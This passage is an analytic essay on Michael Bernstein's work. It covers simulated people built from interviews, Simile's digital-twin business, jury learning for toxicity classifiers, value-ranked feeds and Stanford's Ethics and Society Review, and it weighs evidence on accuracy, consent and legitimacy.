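| One-sided emotional attachment to an agent | 2023 paper, 2024 talk | Agents disclose that they are software, and developers prevent unsuitable replies such as returning a confession of love |
| Errors about what a user wants | 2023 paper | Designers follow established practice for handling AI mistakes |
| Deepfakes, misinformation and tailored persuasion | 2023 paper, 2024 talk | Platforms log what goes into and comes out of each agent |
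| Leaked interviews or misuse of a person's likeness | 2025 brief | Participants can withdraw consent and see an audit log of how others use their agent, and researchers restrict access |
| Trust in an inaccurate simulation | 2025 brief | Users keep to validated tasks, and researchers build tools that show when a simulation is reliable |
| Displacement of real participants | 2023 paper, 2024 talk | Designers use agents for early prototypes or for tests too difficult or risky to run with people |

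Disclosure is a weak remedy for emotional attachment, because Park and colleagues say that people may become attached even when they know the agent is software. Logging works only on platforms willing to do it. The researchers admit that logs can't prevent misuse, but add that such agents took them about a year to build, which might discourage bad actors. However, they published their code, so a bad actor would need much less time.

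The consent safeguards are stronger, and the team has applied some of them. It has not publicly released the interviews or the agents built from them. Participants consented to Stanford holding the data for academic research only, so Simile can't use the data.

Park and colleagues' reassurance in the brief that interview-based agents "consistently reduced biases" compared with demographic ones has not held up well. In the revised paper, interviews alone did not significantly narrow the gap in accuracy between political groups, and they widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 percentage points. Adding survey answers narrowed the political gap from 7.9 points to 5.2.

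### Can simulated people replace real ones?

The Smallville paper states the rule most strictly, saying that agents should "never be a substitute for real human input" in studies and design. Bernstein made the same point to an audience in 2024. Tiwari quotes him as saying, "you really should be engaging with stakeholders and users and communities". He wanted simulation to answer questions that researchers could not otherwise ask.

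But the rule has always had a large exception. The 2023 paper allows agents in early design work when gathering participants "may be challenging", and almost any company could claim that its customers are hard to gather for a study.

Bernstein's later co-authored papers are more permissive. In the position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Jacy Reese Anthis, Bernstein and colleagues argue that researchers can already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, and that wider use may soon be possible. According to the 2026 revision of the interview paper, its findings "do not establish that simulated observations can, or should, replace human observations". The objection in 2023 was one of principle, but by 2026 it was mainly that nobody had yet shown replacement to be justified, so better evidence could overcome it.

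Independent tests of "digital twins", the industry's term for simulations of particular people, have so far given little support for replacing people with them. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about their jobs, built an agent for each, and asked the workers and the agents to judge ideas for new AI products. The agents roughly matched the overall spread of opinion but failed to reproduce individual workers' views. That may be enough for a company that wants to know how many people like an idea, but not for one that wants to know who will object and why.

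Survey researchers have found that simulated respondents make larger errors on unfamiliar questions. In Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. This is a serious problem for market research, which often asks about new products. The report's publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the findings.

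Tianyi Peng and colleagues reported in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (2026) that simulations often resemble a generic person more than the individual they represent. Park and colleagues, in Bernstein's own group, found the same with demographic agents, which matched a generic simulation 75% of the time and the real person only 61%. Agents built from interviews and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73%. The critics are therefore right about simulations based on little personal information, and Bernstein's group has good evidence that more information makes them better.

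There are also reasons to ask real people that don't depend on accuracy. Pew Research Center expects AI to get better at imitating survey answers but says that a core point of polling is that "we ask real people about their views". A simulated patient can give a hospital information but can't refuse its plan, complain about the question or organize other patients, as a real patient can. This is the best defense of Bernstein's rule, because it would still hold if agents became perfectly accurate.

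### Simile and the rule

Simile's business puts the rule under commercial pressure. The company raised $100 million in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026), and its $200 million round in July valued it at $2 billion. Dina names CVS Health, Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront as clients and reports that Simile claims 85–99% accuracy. Simile's website also lists the Brazilian bank Itaú, which helped fund the study of 1,052 people. Bernstein and two of his co-authors disclose in the revised paper that they co-founded Simile. They collected the data before starting the company but revised the paper afterward.

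Descriptions of what the product replaces vary. Dina presents it as an alternative to traditional market research. In a testimonial on the company's website, Wealthfront's head of user research says simulated customers help identify topics for continuing research, which fits Bernstein's rule well. A CVS executive says on the same site that "we don't need to fail fast in front of customers" and that teams can refine an idea until it is ready for the real world. On that account, real customers are involved only after most of the decisions have been made. In Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI*, an investor says the goal is "not to replace human judgment", but that seems to mean the judgment of the executives who use the simulations, not the views of the people simulated.

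Simile's ambitions go well beyond the published evidence. Its launch statement, *The Simulation Company*, promises a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale", but the interview-based agents showed no gain in predicting behavior in economic games. The company's website offers insights from "hard to engage groups", yet the Smallville paper warns that agents may misrepresent marginalized people. The interview study had trouble reaching one such group, people with no high school degree, who made up 2.3% of its participants against a target of 10.6%.

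The CVS project also seems to use much less data per person. According to Bain Capital Ventures, it drew on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people, or about seven each. Some responses may be long, and Simile may add other information. Unless it does, results from two-hour interviews are weak evidence of how accurate the CVS twins are.

None of these statements is Bernstein's. The launch statement is signed by "The Simile Team", and the chief executive is Joon Sung Park, Bernstein's former doctoral student. Bernstein has made no prominent public statement on whether Simile's customers may use simulations without consulting real people. The closest is the caution in the paper's revised version, which he co-authored after the company was founded.

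The cost-benefit account he helped develop gives a reason to worry about those customers, because they can check a simulation only by asking real people, which is the expense they bought the product to avoid. Simile could make checking cheaper through its partnership with Gallup, a polling firm that maintains a nationally representative panel. It could put a sample of each client's questions to the panel and show the client both sets of answers.

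## Who should decide how AI behaves

Even a panel of real people will often disagree, and whoever builds the AI system then has to decide whose answers count. Bernstein addressed this problem in a University of Toronto seminar. In his abstract (SRI, *Designing artificial intelligence to navigate societal disagreement*), he gives toxic comments, misinformation and medical diagnosis as examples where groups "may have irreconcilable disagreements" about the right answer.

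Ordinary training methods hide such disagreements. Developers ask several annotators (people who label examples for a model to learn from) to judge each comment, then keep the majority's answer. If three out of five call a comment harmless, the model learns that it is harmless but not that two people objected. Bernstein says in the abstract that standard measures therefore overestimate how well AI performs. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote, describes a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 on a common measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.73 when researchers properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

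### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes developers choose whose predicted judgments will count. Gordon and colleagues tried it on data from 17,280 annotators, five of whom had rated each of 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The annotators had also stated their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. The method has four steps:

1. A model learns to predict each annotator's ratings, much as a film service predicts what a customer will enjoy. It uses the text of the comment, the annotator's own past ratings and the ratings of people in the same groups.
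2. A developer fills twelve jury seats by describing who should sit in each, such as a conservative or a Black woman.
3. The software picks annotators who fit the descriptions and predicts how each would rate a new comment.
4. It averages the twelve predictions, repeats this for 100 juries that fit the same descriptions, and takes the median of the averages. A result of 1 or more counts as toxic.

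Suppose the model predicts that every woman would rate a comment 1.5 and every man 0.6. Real predictions differ from person to person, but this simplifies the arithmetic. The score from a 12-person jury with m men and w women is then (0.6m + 1.5w) / 12.

| Men | Women | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.90 | Not toxic |
| 7 | 5 | 0.98 | Not toxic |
| 6 | 6 | 1.05 | Toxic |

Giving two of the men's seats to women reverses the verdict, although nobody has changed their mind about the comment. The software can search for the smallest change to the jury that reverses a verdict, so developers can see how much a decision depends on who sits on the jury. They can also vary the jury by topic, for instance by adding women when a comment is about women's rights.

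In tests, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everyone. The standard classifier's error was much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), and jury learning nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62). For the verdicts of groups of ten annotators, the model's average error was 0.27, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. Even so, the jury of six men and six women above passed the threshold by only 0.05, which is less than that average error, so a real jury could easily have decided the other way.

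Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analyzed 16 of these juries. Compared with the original annotators, they had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. The juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, and annotators had disagreed more about the reversed comments than about the rest.

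A reversal is not necessarily an improvement. No live community used these juries, although the researchers call the study a "field evaluation". The form may also have encouraged diversity, and on Bernstein's own premise about design, whoever wrote it helped to pick the jury. The form listed seven options for race and four for gender, and 13 moderators said they had aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness. Anyone who divided the twelve seats evenly among the gender options would have given three to non-binary people, far more than their share of most communities.

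### Is a predicted jury legitimate?

In reporter Tiwari's words, jury learning could give AI decisions "procedural legitimacy". Bernstein's quoted remarks are consistent with this, since he wants developers to choose "the kinds of people who ought to be empowered" to determine what a classifier does. Gordon and colleagues call the method a form of procedural justice, which means they defend how it reaches a decision but don't promise that the outcome will be fair. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, another paper Bernstein co-wrote, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) point out that even the best moderation process can't be effective if users reject its authority.

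However, a jury's authority comes partly from things that predicted jurors never do, such as agreeing to serve. The annotators rated comments for a research dataset, not to serve on juries. They can't step down, and they may never learn of the votes a platform casts in their name. Gordon and colleagues discuss the risk that a leak could reveal personal details about annotators, such as their sexual orientation, but they don't discuss consent to serve.

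Predicted jurors don't deliberate. A real juror might change their vote after hearing someone explain that a mild-looking phrase is a slur. Gordon and colleagues say that they borrow only group voting and juror selection from the courts, and they note that deliberation can also push groups toward extremes. This is a reasonable defense of a tool for sorting more comments than any real jury could read, but a less convincing defense of the legal metaphor, which makes the process sound more democratic than it is.

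The researchers have a better answer to the charge of stereotyping, which is that their model predicts individuals' responses. A version that knew only people's group memberships had an average error of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the full model and 0.90 for the standard classifier. The interface also shows how each juror compares with others in the same group. But developers still assign most seats by group label, assuming the label correlates with relevant experience. The method also works worst for the rarest combinations of identities. The researchers had to drop about 4% of the moderators' juror descriptions because too few people in the dataset fit them.

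Finally, a single developer can choose the jury, whereas in an American court the opposing sides argue over who should serve. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform could blame its jury for unpopular decisions. They propose that organizations publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try out alternatives, and they compare the resulting debate to a legal challenge over jury selection. Jury learning is more legitimate than a hidden majority vote if these safeguards are in place, because the people affected can see the choice and contest it. Otherwise, it mostly gives whoever runs the platform finer control.

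### Who sets the values in a feed?

A feed that ranks posts by a societal value raises the same problem, since somebody has to choose the value and its weight. In the 2023 Stanford HAI article, Bernstein and his co-authors ask, "Who gets to decide which values are included?" They suggest that some goals, such as reducing incitement to violence, might seem uncontroversial in a healthy democracy, but they point out that TikTok wanted to be a "happy corner of the internet" and that Meta said amplifying politics was not a goal for Threads. They ask whether it is democratic to promote civic debate if that makes a feed less enjoyable.

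One option is to let users choose how to rank their own feeds, using software called "middleware". Bernstein and his co-authors like that this avoids many difficult questions, but they point out that very few users ever change default settings. Whoever sets the default therefore decides for almost everyone, which limits what personal sliders can achieve. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited people to set their own weights, which few users would do unprompted.

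The HAI article calls for a process to choose defaults and suggests combining democratic participation with a bill of rights, presumably so that a majority could not vote away a minority's protections. It doesn't specify who would take part or who would write the bill of rights.

The First Amendment limits the US government's power over speech. The group asks whether the amendment protects a platform's choice of values and whether it would let the government have any say in them, but leaves both questions open. If the amendment does protect such choices, officials could not easily require a feed to serve democratic values, and the proposal would depend largely on the goodwill of platforms. The group also worries that an autocratic government could impose its own values on a platform that operates worldwide.

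Their answer is that an "important first step" is to make a feed's values explicit so that people can debate them. This is sensible, because people can't object to a weight they don't know exists. But a company's engineers could make values explicit among themselves and still keep them secret from everyone else, and the article doesn't propose requiring companies to publish them. Explicit values could also help an autocrat. Once a platform can score posts for something such as support for protest, an official who wants fewer of those posts only has to order a change to one weight.

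### Reviewing research before funding it

Bernstein does not think better software is enough. In his Toronto abstract, he pairs jury learning with an "organizational architecture", the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). This Stanford process requires researchers to address a project's risks to society before they receive funding.

American universities already have Institutional Review Boards, but these protect the people who take part in studies. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes the federal rule that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board may therefore have to review a harmless survey of 20 volunteers but not an algorithm that could affect thousands of prison sentences.

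Bernstein credits the philosopher Debra Satz with distinguishing risks to human society from risks to human subjects. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, he says her email about this distinction "gave words to much of the uncertainty" he had felt as a computer scientist, and he turned it into the idea of a review connected to grants.

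*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Applicants write a statement, usually at least a page long, about their project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also say how they will reduce those risks, a requirement the organizers added because early applicants tended to argue that the harms were unlikely. The funder first selects the proposals it wants to support. At least two professors, one from the general field and one with a different perspective, then read each selected proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, and some applicants have to answer its questions before it makes a recommendation. The funder makes the final decision.

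The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is tied to funding because researchers can ignore a voluntary checklist, and a conference reviews their work only when it is finished. Most researchers need money while they can still change their plans. When one team proposed a way to sense stress at work, the panel asked how the design would guard against surveillance by governments and employers. The team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. That could influence other researchers, but it would not bind an employer who bought the technology.

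In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the seed grants to respond further, and eventually supported all 41 proposals. For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. Researchers from 23 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to use the ESR again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%).

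Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape and called it a "very pleasant" surprise that the process could "benefit the design of half of projects". The survey doesn't quite show that benefit, because respondents reported whether the ESR had influenced a design, not whether it had improved it, and a third of the projects didn't respond. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, only four could identify a concrete change, though one was considering reorganizing an entire project around privacy. Six others expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun. The study also had no comparison group, and some participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review.

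The perfect approval record could mean that coaching works or that the panel is too lenient. At least one panelist wanted to veto several projects. Some of the engineers interviewed worried instead that fear of possible harm would stop researchers from studying important questions.

In November 2024, Bernstein and six colleagues reported more results in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which Stanford HAI (2024) published. By then the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, representing more than $67 million in research funds. Bias was a risk in 80% of the HAI projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures don't measure how much harm the review has prevented. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) includes the ESR among measures that have raised awareness but still have a long way to go in changing research practice.

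Stanford HAI has kept the process. Its call for proposals, *2026 Seed Grants*, requires an ESR statement and lists the review's recommendations among the selection criteria. The founders hoped that other universities would copy them, but the 2024 letter mentions none that had. The ESR also doesn't cover companies such as Simile, which get their money from investors.

### Regulation and extreme risk

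The letter to the NSF, a government agency that funds research, is Bernstein's clearest statement on public policy among these works. He and his colleagues advise the agency to ask applicants about possible harms as well as benefits, and to recruit reviewers who can judge them. Their proposal covers public research grants, not AI companies. It would also weaken the team's 2021 argument that the ESR did not threaten academic freedom because researchers could seek money elsewhere. That would be harder if a national funder applied similar tests.

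Bernstein and colleagues were somewhat wary of regulation in the 2021 paper. They wrote that organizations often respond to it with compliance efforts that change little, and they saw an advantage in the ESR not being bound by the rules that govern Institutional Review Boards. But they recognized that policy can reach organizations that would never volunteer. These views are not a position on any particular AI law.

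The 2021 paper uses the phrase "existential risk" to mean a threat to an organization, not to humanity. The most alarming case in the NSF letter involves people misusing AI, rather than AI escaping human control. Someone could design poisons with a tool for predicting whether new chemicals are toxic. The researchers found existing guidance inadequate and asked the ESR for more help, which led it to develop a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

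Bernstein has some connection to research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. The 2023 HAI article asks whether encoding social science measures could help with alignment beyond social media, and NeurIPS's *Keynote Talk* (2024) lists him as a speaker at a workshop on pluralistic alignment, which concerns AI for people whose values conflict. But the HAI article, the ESR paper, the NSF letter and the research statement on his homepage do not discuss human extinction or loss of control over AI. This omission is not evidence that he dismisses these risks or that he is concerned about them.
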